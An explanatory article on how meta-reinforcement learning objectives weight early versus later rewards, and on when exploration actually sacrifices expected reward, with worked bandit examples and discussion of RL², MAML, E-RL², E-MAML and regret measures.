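# Reward accounting in meta-reinforcement learning and whether exploration looks costly

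## How does a meta-reinforcement learning setup decide which rewards count?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many setups discount the return by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1, so that distant rewards count less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return on a single task.

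That search takes a lot of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best Atari-playing programs of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player needed 2 hours. They attributed the gap mostly to prior knowledge, which people bring to a new game and an untrained network lacks. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to supply this knowledge by training an agent on many related tasks, so that it learns how to learn the next task quickly. This includes learning how to explore, which means taking actions to gain information.

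*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef. Every home kitchen has its own layout, and a robot that had to learn each one from nothing would take too long and might do damage. So its makers train it beforehand on a range of kitchens. This range is the task distribution, from which training draws one task (here, one kitchen) at a time. An episode here is one dinner, and a trial is all the dinners the robot cooks in one kitchen, carrying over what it learns from each dinner to the next. When the trial ends, training draws a new kitchen and the robot starts again without any memory of the old one.

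Meta-reinforcement learning has two nested learning loops. Within a trial, the inner loop turns the experience gathered so far in this kitchen into a policy for what comes next. Across trials, the outer loop adjusts the inner loop so that it does better on kitchens in general. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) draw the same division in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, using a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The outer stage learns the basics of driving, and the inner stage works out how slippery the current track is and adjusts the driving.

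The outer loop needs a score for each trial so that it can improve the inner loop. Suppose the robot spends its first evening opening every cupboard and serves no dinner. That search may make all the later dinners better. The designer decides whether the first evening lowers the score by choosing the reward accounting, which is the rule that sets which rewards in a trial count toward the score and how much weight each one gets.

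### The objective as a list of weights

Beck and colleagues write the common objective of the field in a form that makes this choice explicit. Number the episodes of a trial from 0 to $H-1$, and let $G_h$ be the return of episode $h$. The outer loop looks for the inner-loop parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=K}^{H-1}G_h\right]\right].$$

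The outer expectation averages over tasks $M$ from the task distribution $p(M)$, and the inner one averages over the chance events within a trial. Each trial has $H$ episodes, and $K$ is the index of the first episode whose return counts.

With $K=0$, every reward counts from the robot's first step into the kitchen, which is cumulative scoring. With $K$ above 0, the trial opens with unscored exploration. For example, with $K=2$ and $H=5$, the robot's first two dinners don't count and the next three do. Beck and colleagues tie the choice to the application. Some users can accept a period in which performance does not matter, as long as the final policy solves the task, while others need good performance from the start. The two objectives lead to different learned behaviour because an unscored period permits more risk.

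$K$ marks the point where scoring begins, but the agent can keep exploring after that. In the survey's example, an agent uses up its unscored episodes without finding the goal. It keeps searching in the next episode, at a penalty, and only then takes the direct route.

A small rewriting covers more cases. Give each episode a weight $w_h$ and maximise

$$J_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}w_h\,G_h\right]\right].$$

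The survey's objective is the case in which the weights are 0 before episode $K$ and 1 from there on. For a trial of four dinners, the main schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Weights on the four episodes |
|---|---|
| Cumulative scoring ($K=0$) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Unscored exploration ($K=2$) | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Final-episode scoring ($K=3$) | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Early rewards counted in part | for example 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 |

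Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doesn't change the ranking of policies. Losing a point of return at dinner $h$ lowers the robot's score by $w_h$ points, while any later gains from what it learned are weighted by the dinners at which they occur. This is why, as Beck and colleagues observe, the best amount of exploration in the scored part of a trial grows with the number of scored episodes that remain. A designer who wants to exempt part of an episode can use the same scheme with weights on single steps.

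In the formulas above, the discount inside $G_h$ restarts with each episode. In some algorithms it runs through the whole trial, so the effective weights fall over time even when the nominal list is all ones. Duan and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ in all their experiments. With that discount, the first reward of the second episode has a weight of $0.99^{52}$, or about 0.59, relative to the first reward of the trial if the first episode lasts 52 steps, and about 0.08 if it lasts 250. Rewards lost to early exploration therefore count for more, relative to later gains, than the list 1, 1 suggests.

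### RL²: one memory, every reward

The two standard examples are algorithms from 2016 and 2017, which sit at opposite ends of the table. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, still treat them as the two methods on which many others build, and Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, use both as baselines for a new design.

RL², from Duan and colleagues, puts the whole inner loop into the memory of a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the current state of the environment, its own last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It uses these and its internal state to produce the next action and an updated internal state. RL² keeps the internal state between episodes and resets it at the end of the trial. The network's weights stay fixed throughout the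 trial, so the internal state must store anything the robot learns about this kitchen.

The outer loop is a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the trial as one long sequence. It changes the network's weights to raise the expected total discounted reward of the entire trial. In the survey's terms this is $K=0$, apart from the discount. Because the sequence continues across episodes, an action in the first episode can receive credit for a reward in the second. Training therefore favors exploration if it raises the total, after subtracting any reward lost while exploring.

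In one experiment, Duan and colleagues placed an agent in randomly generated mazes that it saw only through images, with a hidden target. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Each training trial consisted of two episodes in the same maze, each up to 250 steps long. On new small mazes, the agent from the best training run took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of those mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. The agent evidently remembered some of what it had seen, though in some trials it lost track of the target and kept searching in the second episode.

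Every step of the first search lowered the training score by 0.04, but the agent never had to choose between gathering information and earning reward in the maze. It had to search to reach the target in the first episode, so an agent maximizing only that episode's reward would have searched too.

### MAML: one batch to adapt on, the next to score

The other standard algorithm is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced for supervised and reinforcement learning alike. It has no need of a memory network. What the outer loop learns is a set of starting parameters $\phi_0$ for an ordinary policy, and the inner loop is plain gradient ascent from that starting point. For each task in training, the algorithm goes through four steps:

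1. Run the starting policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Use the rewards in that batch to estimate which change in the parameters would raise the return, and take a step in that direction: $\phi_1=\phi_0+\alpha\nabla_{\phi_0}\hat J_0(\phi_0)$, where $\hat J_0$ is the return estimated from the batch and $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Run the adapted policy $\phi_1$ for a second batch of episodes in the same task.
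4. Change $\phi_0$ so that the return of the second batch goes up.

In the simplest case, each batch is a single episode, so $K=1$, $H=2$ and the weights are 0 and 1. Finn and colleagues ran a navigation experiment in which a point must reach an unknown position in a square. They adapted on 20 episodes during training, so the first 20 weights are 0.

The rewards from the first batch determine the gradient step in the inner loop. If a robot's first twenty dinners all earned nothing, it would have little to adapt from. However, the score that the outer loop maximises does not include these rewards.

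Giving early rewards zero weight removes the penalty for exploring in the first batch, but it does not by itself give the starting policy any credit for gathering useful data. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the original MAML update leaves this credit out. The update accounts for how $\phi_0$ affects the adapted policy through the gradient step, but not for its effect on which episodes the first batch contains. Beck and colleagues explain that implementations often omit the terms for this second effect because they make the gradient estimate much noisier, and that omitting them biases the training. Zero weight on early rewards is therefore weak evidence about how much an agent explores, which also depends on whether the outer loop credits early actions for later rewards.

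### What the agent sees, what trains it and what the paper prints

So far, "the rewards that count" has meant the rewards in the outer loop's score. In practice, every experiment has three records of reward, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

*The observed record* contains the rewards that the agent receives as information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy seldom takes the reward as an input. In meta-reinforcement learning it usually has to, because the agent doesn't know in advance which behavior earns reward in the current task. Beck and colleagues include the last reward in the agent's observation for this reason. The robot can learn about the left-hand oven from a bad result, whether or not that dinner counts against its score.

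*The training record* holds the rewards that enter the outer loop's score, with their weights. It can differ from the observed record, and Stadie and colleagues built a variant of RL² around the difference. In their version, E-RL², some episodes of a trial are for exploring and the rest for exploiting. The network receives all the rewards as inputs in both kinds of episode. When the outer loop computes the return for its update, it sets the rewards from the exploring episodes to zero. The agent sees that a square paid 1 and can use the fact later, but the 1 itself adds nothing to the score. (Stadie and colleagues also use the word "trial" for a single run through a task, which is an episode in the vocabulary used here.)

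*The reported record* is what the reader of a paper sees, and it often contains no rewards. *Meta-World* (2019), a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, defines a success criterion for each task and uses it for every evaluation, on the grounds that reward values are a poor guide to how successful a policy is. The maze results above are reported as path lengths. When papers do report returns, those returns may come from any part of the trial. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that papers often convey their performance measures through figures and captions and rarely define them mathematically. Their own formal scheme measures the test score on extra episodes after adaptation has finished.

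Even the original RL² was trained on a different measure of reward from the one reported. Duan and colleagues also tested it on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. They reported the undiscounted total over all pulls, but in training they discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per pull, so in a run of 500 pulls the last one counted less than 1% as much as the first. In the hardest setting, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method designed for such problems. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, it did equally well, so they concluded that the reinforcement learning algorithm in the outer loop was the bottleneck. That may be right, but their test doesn't rule out the discount as part of the cause, because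 discounting later rewards also reduces the benefit of trying out 50 levers early.

It can also be hard to find out which rewards count in training, because a paper's general formula may not match its algorithm. Najar and colleagues introduce meta-reinforcement learning with a formula that sums the rewards of one episode, but their training algorithm joins the episodes of a trial into one sequence and computes the learning signal over all of it, as in RL².

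Changing only the reported record does not change the trained agent. The training score determined its parameters, so it will open the same cupboards on the first evening whether the paper reports the result from the first dinner, the last dinner or the average.

McLean and colleagues let each MAML and RL² agent adapt to a test task for 10 episodes, then report its success rate over 3 more episodes per goal location. This protocol suits MAML, whose training objective also excludes rewards from the adaptation episodes. RL², however, is trained to maximize all rewards from the first step, including those in the ten episodes that the evaluation leaves out. With the newer version of the benchmark's rewards, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two algorithms, but the agents could still have behaved very differently during the first ten episodes.

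The choice of which episodes to count can also determine which method looks better. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) compared several trained agents on simulated running and walking tasks and plotted the return of each of the first five episodes. Only RL² and their own method, variBAD, adapted to the task within the first episode. PEARL, a method that guesses at the task and acts on the guess for a whole episode, did well from the third episode on, and then slightly exceeded a reference agent that knew the task in advance. PEARL would therefore look poor or excellent depending on whether the first or the fifth episode was reported. Zintgraf and colleagues wanted high return within a single episode, and they regard the later episodes as irrelevant to that goal.

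The reported score can affect behaviour only indirectly, through selection. If researchers train several agents and keep the one with the best reported score, as Duan and colleagues did for the maze table, the choice of score affects which agent they report but not how any agent acts. A report may also include episodes that training never scored. On the robot-arm tasks, Najar and colleagues train on trials of 5 episodes and evaluate on trials of 25, so most of the evaluation episodes have no counterpart in the training score.

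### Why the accounting matters

An agent that passes up a reward to learn something is often said to show instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour that occurs because of what it makes possible later. This reading assumes that the agent gave something up, and the training record shows whether the forgone reward counted. Zintgraf and colleagues describe the ideal case under cumulative scoring, the Bayes-optimal agent, which does as well as possible given its uncertainty about the task and gathers information only when this raises its expected return. When such an agent forgoes a reward that counts, it does so because it expects the information to add more to its return than the reward would. If the forgone reward had a weight of zero, we can infer much less from the same action, because forgoing the reward did not lower the agent's return. A robot that opens every cupboard on an unscored first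 evening may look exactly like one that does so on a scored evening, but only the second has given up anything that its training counted.

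## When does gathering information cost reward?

Whether exploration gives up reward depends on how much reward the agent could have expected from its other options, given what it knew at the time. For example, a robot that serves no dinner on its first evening gives up reward only if it could have served one.

The point of comparison is the greedy action, meaning the one with the highest expected immediate reward under the agent's current beliefs. The sacrifice in any action is the expected immediate reward that the agent gives up by not taking the greedy one. Write $b_t$ for the agent's beliefs at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action it takes, and $\bar r(a,b)$ for the expected immediate reward of action $a$ under beliefs $b$. The sacrifice is then

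$$\sigma_t=\max_a \bar r(a,b_t)-\bar r(a_t,b_t).$$

The sacrifice $\sigma_t$ is zero for the greedy action and can't be negative. The scored sacrifice is $w_t\sigma_t$, where $w_t$ is the weight that the reward accounting gives to step $t$.

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) already defined the expected cost of exploring an action as the value of the current best action minus the value of the explored one, and weighed this cost against the value of the information. Those values are total discounted returns. The definition here uses only immediate reward, which separates what the agent gives up now from what it may get back later.

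### A safe arm and an unknown arm

One example is a bandit with two levers, or arms. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm has a 0.3 probability of being good. If it is good, every pull pays 1; otherwise, every pull pays 0. The agent knows these odds but not whether the arm is good. Each pull is a one-step episode, and a trial is $N$ pulls on the same pair of arms.

On the first pull, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.3, so the greedy choice is the safe arm, and trying the unknown arm sacrifices 0.2 in expected reward. That one pull reveals whether the unknown arm is good. If it is, the agent stays with it and earns 1 per pull; if not, the agent returns to the safe arm and earns 0.5. Averaged over tasks, the agent earns $0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.5=0.65$ on each later pull, which is 0.15 more than it would earn from the safe arm alone.

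Dearden and colleagues' formula for the value of perfect information also gives 0.15 when applied to the reward of a single pull. Learning an action's true value is worth something only if it changes what the agent does next. Here that happens with probability 0.3, and the change is worth 0.5. They treat the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of one exploratory action, because one try usually gives only partial information about the action's true value. The bound is exact in this example because one try gives full information.

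### Why a negative reward is a poor sign of a sacrifice

Exploring in the example sacrifices 0.2 of expected reward, even though no reward is negative. In three tasks out of ten, the exploratory pull earns 1, twice as much as the safe arm, but it is still a sacrifice in expectation because the agent could not have known the result beforehand. The sacrifice therefore can't be seen in the log of a single trial. It can be seen only in the average over many tasks, where first pulls of the unknown arm earn 0.3 and first pulls of the safe arm earn 0.5.

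An agent can also receive negative rewards without sacrificing any reward. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, the safe arm gives −0.5 and the unknown arm averages −0.7. An agent that always chooses the safe arm then receives only negative rewards, but it has sacrificed nothing. Trying the unknown arm still sacrifices 0.2 on average, because subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the difference between the arms. The step penalty in the mazes of Duan and colleagues was a constant of this kind, since the agent received it whichever way it moved.

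Even when an action both earns a negative reward and sacrifices reward, the logged reward may not match the size of the sacrifice. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or crawl to a nearby bush for a reward of −5. The bush is the better food source in 10% of cases. The log records −5 for the crawl, but the sacrifice is 26, the difference between the two rewards.

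Unlike in a bandit, the caterpillar makes its sacrifice on one step and gets the information on the next. It gives up reward by crawling to the bush, then learns about the bush by eating there. By then eating is probably the greedy action, since the only alternative is to crawl again. A step-by-step measure also misses the second meal of 21 that the caterpillar would have had on the weed in the meantime. When actions move the agent around, a fairer measure of the sacrifice compares the expected reward over the whole detour with what the agent would have expected from staying put.

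Movement creates a second complication, because an agent may give up reward to reach a better position rather than to learn. A caterpillar that already knew the bush was better would give up the same 26 to get there and learn nothing. Lidayan and colleagues separate these motives by splitting the value of any situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth if the agent had learned nothing since the start, and the value of information is whatever its experience adds to that. Either part can make up for a sacrifice. A bandit has no positions, so only information can make up for a sacrifice there, which makes it the cleanest setting for studying the question.

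### When the sacrifice pays off

Number the pulls from 1 and give pull $t$ the weight $w_t$. Trying the unknown arm first raises the score when

$$0.2\,w_1<0.15\sum_{t=2}^{N}w_t.$$

Under cumulative scoring, all the weights are 1. An agent that explores first has an expected total of $0.3+0.65(N-1)=0.65N-0.35$, against $0.5N$ from the safe arm. Exploring therefore earns less over two pulls (0.95 against 1), but more over three (1.6 against 1.5) and ten (6.15 against 5). The agent should try the unknown arm on the first pull or not at all, because a later try gives up the same 0.2 in expected reward and leaves fewer pulls on which to use the result.

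If the pulls go on forever and each counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the later gains add up to $0.15\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This exceeds 0.2 when $\gamma$ is above $4/7$, or about 0.57. Duan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which is well above this.

The thresholds depend on the agent's beliefs. If the unknown arm is good with probability $p$, exploring sacrifices $0.5-p$ in expected reward and gains $0.5p$ per later pull. At $\gamma=0.9$, exploring raises expected return whenever $p$ is above about 9%.

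In practice, one pull rarely settles so much. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) models a case in which information arrives slowly. The paper is mainly about several players who learn from each other's pulls, but it begins with a single agent in continuous time. The safe arm yields reward at a steady rate $s$. The risky arm yields nothing if it is bad, and if it is good it yields lumps of reward at random times, at an average rate $g$, so an early lack of reward is consistent with either type. When the agent believes with probability $p$ that the risky arm is good, playing it has an opportunity cost of $s-gp$. An agent that considers only immediate reward switches to the safe arm once $p$ falls below $s/g$. A forward-looking agent keeps playing the risky arm for a while below that point, and Cripps and colleagues use the word "experiments"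 only for this play, which sacrifices expected immediate reward.

The forward-looking agent gives up when its belief reaches

$$p^*=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+1)(g-s)+\mu s},$$

where $\mu$ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm pays out. For example, with $s=0.5$, $g=1$ and $\mu=1$, the greedy switching point is 0.5 and the optimal one is 1/3. Suppose the agent starts out 60% confident in the risky arm and no payment comes. At first it gives up nothing, because the risky arm is the greedy choice. As the silence continues its confidence falls below 50%, and from then on the same action costs more and more. At 1/3, where the cost has reached 0.17 per unit of time, the agent changes to the safe arm for good. Its behaviour looks the same from the start until the switch, and only the later part of it is a sacrifice.

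### Changing the accounting, then the payoffs

In the two-arm example, setting $w_1=0$ leaves the first pull out of the score. The left side of the condition becomes zero, so exploring scores higher if even one scored pull follows. In a trial of two pulls, the agent that explores now scores 0.65 and the agent that stays safe scores 0.5, whereas exploring scored lower when both pulls counted. The threshold at three pulls and the threshold on the discount factor both disappear.

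An exploring agent still collects 0.3 on average from a first pull that could have brought 0.5, so a plot of raw rewards by pull would start with the same 0.2 dip as under cumulative scoring. But the scored sacrifice is zero because the training score doesn't include this dip.

Beck and colleagues write that it is always optimal to explore in unscored episodes, since the agent receives no reward there. However, exploring is better than not exploring only if the result can change a later choice. If the safe arm gave a reward of 1, nothing the agent learned would be useful. Either first pull would lead to the same score, so the training signal would not favour either.

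If every reward counts again but the safe arm's reward drops to 0.2, the unknown arm becomes the greedy choice, because its expected reward is still 0.3. Trying it sacrifices no expected reward, and an agent with only one pull left would choose it too. The pull still yields useful information, because an agent that finds the arm to be bad can switch to the safe one. Later pulls then average 0.44, compared with 0.3 for an agent that always stuck to the unknown arm. Refusing to explore would immediately lower expected reward by 0.1. Seven times out of ten, though, the first pull returns 0 when a sure 0.2 was available, and a reader who saw only those logs might think the agent was giving up reward for information.

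The two changes are independent of each other, which gives four cases:

| | Informative action is greedy (safe arm pays 0.2) | Informative action is not greedy (safe arm pays 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early reward counts** | No sacrifice | Sacrifice of 0.2, all of it scored; worthwhile from three pulls on |
| **Early reward does not count** | No sacrifice | Sacrifice of 0.2 in the raw rewards; scored sacrifice of 0 |

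The agent gives up reward that counts toward its training score only in the top right cell. In a trial of three or more pulls, however, the best policy in all four cells is to pull the unknown arm once and then keep pulling whichever arm is better. A researcher therefore can't tell which cell the agent is in just by watching it. Identifying the cell requires both the weights in the training score and the expected payoffs of the actions the agent passed over.

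Those expected payoffs are hard to apply in practice because they depend on beliefs. A researcher who designed the task distribution can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after any history and measure the sacrifice against that. A trained network may use different odds. If it acts as though the unknown arm has a 60% chance of being good, pulling that arm is greedy by its own estimate, even though the researcher records a sacrifice of 0.2. The last pull of a trial offers a partial check, provided the agent can tell that it is the last. Information has no further use then, so an agent with correct estimates that has never tried the unknown arm should choose the safe one. If the agent still chooses the unknown arm, a mistaken estimate is a more likely explanation than the value of information.

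### Exploration as reward maximisation over beliefs

The calculations for the two arms are a small instance of a general construction, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how actions lead to rewards and new states. The Bayes-adaptive version enlarges the state to include the agent's beliefs about which task it is in. Beck and colleagues set it out as follows:

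- A state is a pair $(s_t,b_t)$ of the physical situation and the current belief, which is a probability distribution over tasks.
- The reward for an action is its expected reward under that belief, $R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim b_t}[R(s_t,a_t)]$.
- After each action, the belief changes by Bayes' rule in the light of what the agent observed.

The two-arm problem has three such states: the arm is unknown, known to be good or known to be bad. Pulling the safe arm in the first state gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the belief unchanged. Pulling the unknown arm gives 0.3 in expectation and leads to one of the other two states, which are worth 1 and 0.5 for each remaining pull. For an agent that plans ahead over these states, the best expected total is 0.5 with one pull left, 1 with two and 1.6 with three, and exploring becomes the better choice at three. The agent maximises expected reward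 with no added bonus for curiosity or exploration, and the information counts because it leads to states with higher expected reward.

*Knowledge is reward* (2021) concludes that standard reinforcement learning techniques can solve the exploration problem once beliefs are part of the state. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes this method as absorbing exploration into the reward structure. That paper credits the method to Duff (2002), while Lidayan and colleagues trace it to Bellman and Kalaba (1959).

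Beck and colleagues point out that the standard objective in this process sums the expected rewards from the first step, so it matches cumulative scoring. To represent unscored exploration, they set the initial rewards to zero. The same method then finds the best policy for the new objective, and that policy may be quite different. In their kitchen example, the best use of unscored episodes may be to search every drawer and the whole pantry before cooking anything. If every reward counts, it may be better to look for utensils while a pot of water comes to the boil, and to accept a worse knife.

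The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the expected total in this process, but it generally earns less than an agent that knows the task from the start, because it may need extra actions to gather information (*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). An informed agent would earn $0.65N$ on the two arms, 0.35 more than the best uninformed one in a trial of three pulls or more. An optimal explorer doesn't always discover the truth, so a failure to explore doesn't prove that an agent was badly trained. Lidayan and colleagues note that if the caterpillar's discount factor is small enough, the best policy is to eat on the weed and never check the bush. In a two-pull trial under cumulative scoring, an optimal agent likewise leaves the unknown arm alone, even though the arm is good in 30% of tasks.

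Exact solutions are rare because the set of possible beliefs grows too quickly. In 1998, Dearden and colleagues knew of solutions only for very restricted cases, mostly bandits. Meta-reinforcement learning avoids the exact calculation by training a policy on many sampled tasks. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that agents trained this way learn Bayes-optimal behaviour in bandits.

### Cumulative regret and simple regret

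Bandit theory has its own version of the choice between counting early rewards and leaving them out. Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm that the agent pulls in round $t$, and $J_n$ the arm that it recommends after $n$ rounds. Then

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\right),\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}.$$

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every pull, while simple regret is the shortfall of the final recommendation alone. They correspond to cumulative scoring and final-episode scoring, respectively. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) states that choosing a suboptimal arm before the last step "does not contribute to simple regret". This is why people call minimising simple regret pure exploration.

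Regret compares the agent's choice with the arm that is actually best, while sacrifice compares it with the arm that looks best to the agent. On the first pull of the original example, choosing the safe arm has an expected regret of 0.15, because the unknown arm might be good, but involves no sacrifice. Choosing the unknown arm has an expected regret of 0.35, and the difference of 0.2 is the sacrifice. An agent can therefore accumulate regret for a whole trial without making any sacrifice.

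Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, motivate the distinction with two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every round matters because the patients are ill and each wrong treatment harms them. A company comparing skin cream formulas tests them before it sells any, and what matters is the quality of the formula it finally sells.

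They then proved that the two aims conflict. Take any strategy whose expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function $\varepsilon(n)$ on every bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1 at random. For any set of three or more such arms, with success probabilities that all differ from each other and from 1, there is an order of the arms in which

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}.$$

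Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret that the strategy can't avoid. The clause about the order of the arms is needed because a strategy that always pulls the first arm is perfect whenever that arm is the best.

At best, cumulative regret grows as $\ln n$. With that rate, the formula gives a simple regret that falls no faster than a power of $n$. By contrast, pulling all arms equally often and recommending the one with the best average makes simple regret fall exponentially in $n$.

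This is because an agent must soon stop pulling arms that look poor to keep cumulative regret low, so it pulls each of them only about $\ln n$ times. Suppose the best of three arms gives a reward half the time. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that gives up on that arm after 7 straight failures will wrongly abandon it in about 0.8% of cases. Equal sampling pulls the arm 333 times, and the chance that every pull fails is about 1 in $10^{100}$.

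*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) condenses the result to $r_n\ge\exp(-C\overline R_n)$, where $\overline R_n$ is a close relative of the expected cumulative regret, and concludes that the two goals call for different algorithms. This summary is fair, but the conflict is narrower than the formula suggests, because it concerns only how fast the errors shrink. Bubeck and colleagues also show that low cumulative regret guarantees a fairly good recommendation. If the agent recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, the expected simple regret is exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$.

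They also say that the bound should be read as describing very large $n$. In simulations with 20 arms, they compared equal sampling with UCB, a method designed for low cumulative regret that always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. At moderate numbers of rounds, UCB gave better recommendations. Equal sampling spreads its pulls over all 20 arms, while UCB soon concentrates on the few that might be best.

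The theorem does not cover the example with the safe and the unknown arm, which has only two arms. In a trial of two pulls, cumulative scoring favours pulling the safe arm first, while final-episode scoring favours the unknown one. From three pulls on, both favour the unknown arm first, and since a single pull reveals everything, the agent has no reason to go on testing under either scheme. With noisy arms, the agent must repeatedly decide how much longer to test, and the two schemes can favour different answers even in long trials. Meta-reinforcement learning also averages over a known range of tasks, whereas the theorem requires a guarantee on every possible bandit. Its exact rates therefore may not apply to a trained agent, but the underlying mechanism does, because each extra test of a poor-looking arm lowers the score only if that pull counts.

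## Is unscored exploration free of every cost?

Setting the early weights to zero removes one drawback of exploring, because training no longer counts the reward the agent gives up. The agent still has only a limited number of steps before scoring begins, and it can't undo some of what it does in them. It also has to learn to explore during training, and in several experiments it failed to.

### How training leaves the early rewards out

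Stadie and colleagues built unscored exploration into both standard algorithms. E-RL², their variant of RL², shows the network every reward but masks those from exploring episodes in the training return. For an action at step $i$ of a trial that ends at step $T$, that return is

$$R_i=\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_j,$$

where $\chi_j$ is 0 if step $j$ belongs to an exploring episode and 1 if it belongs to an exploiting one. The sum runs to the end of the trial, so an action in an exploring episode gets credit only for rewards in the exploiting episodes that follow. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the same masking as an option for training language models that search for answers.

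MAML already leaves the first batch of rewards out of its score, so E-MAML, the other variant, changes how early behaviour gets credit. Let $\bar\tau$ be an episode from the starting policy $\pi_{\phi_0}$, and $\tau$ an episode from the policy after its update, $\pi_{U(\phi_0,\bar\tau)}$. The expected return after the update is

$$\iint R(\tau)\,\pi_{U(\phi_0,\bar\tau)}(\tau)\,\pi_{\phi_0}(\bar\tau)\,d\bar\tau\,d\tau .$$

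The starting parameters $\phi_0$ appear twice, because they affect both the adapted policy and the data that the update uses. Differentiating the product gives two terms, which the algorithm estimates from $n$ samples:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau^i)\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi_{U(\phi_0,\bar\tau)}(\tau^i)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau^i)\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi_{\phi_0}(\bar\tau^i).$$

The left-hand sum is the original MAML gradient. The right-hand sum makes an early episode $\bar\tau^i$ more likely if the policy that learned from it then gets a high return. The early episode's own return, $R(\bar\tau^i)$, appears in neither sum and matters only through the update $U$.

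Stadie and colleagues thought the extra term would let the starting policy explore more, since it could gather useful data without regard to its own reward, and they named the algorithm E-MAML to reflect this exploration. But they added that the validity of this interpretation "remains an open question". The term is one of what Beck and colleagues call sampling corrections, which implementations of MAML often omit as too noisy. There is good reason for the doubt, because E-MAML restores this term but adds no bonus for novelty or curiosity. The term reinforces whatever early behaviour came before good later returns, including narrow, repetitive behaviour if that led to the best update.

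### Krazy World and the mazes

Stadie and colleagues designed Krazy World, a grid of coloured squares, to test the two variants. Goal squares give a reward of 1 without ending the episode, and death squares end it. Other squares block the agent, make it slide, teleport it or refill its energy, which it needs to move. Each new task may shuffle the colours and the effects of the controls, so the agent has to find out what each colour and control does. It sees only the nine squares around it.

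On 64 test worlds, E-RL² reached the best final score. E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million training steps, and E-RL² overtook it at around 14 million. MAML ended up close to E-MAML but took much longer to get there. RL² did comparatively badly and varied a lot between runs. Stadie and colleagues observed that its agent found a single goal square and then stopped exploring.

This is consistent with scored early rewards discouraging exploration. But a world can hold several goals, so looking for another could have increased total reward even under cumulative scoring. An unfamiliar square might be a death square, though, which would end the episode and any chance of further reward. The behaviour could be reasonable caution or a failure of training, and the results don't show which. The comparison also favours E-RL². The test scored only the fourth and fifth episodes, so both recurrent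 agents had three to explore. E-RL² had also trained with three unscored episodes, while RL² had trained to maximise reward in every episode.

The ranking was different in the mazes, which were 20 squares by 20 and had a penalty for hitting a wall. RL² and E-RL² did better than MAML and E-MAML, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to the value of memory in a maze. MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls. E-MAML and RL² occasionally solved a maze, and E-RL² solved many. Each variant still beat the algorithm it came from, so leaving out early rewards, or crediting early behaviour properly, helped in both environments.

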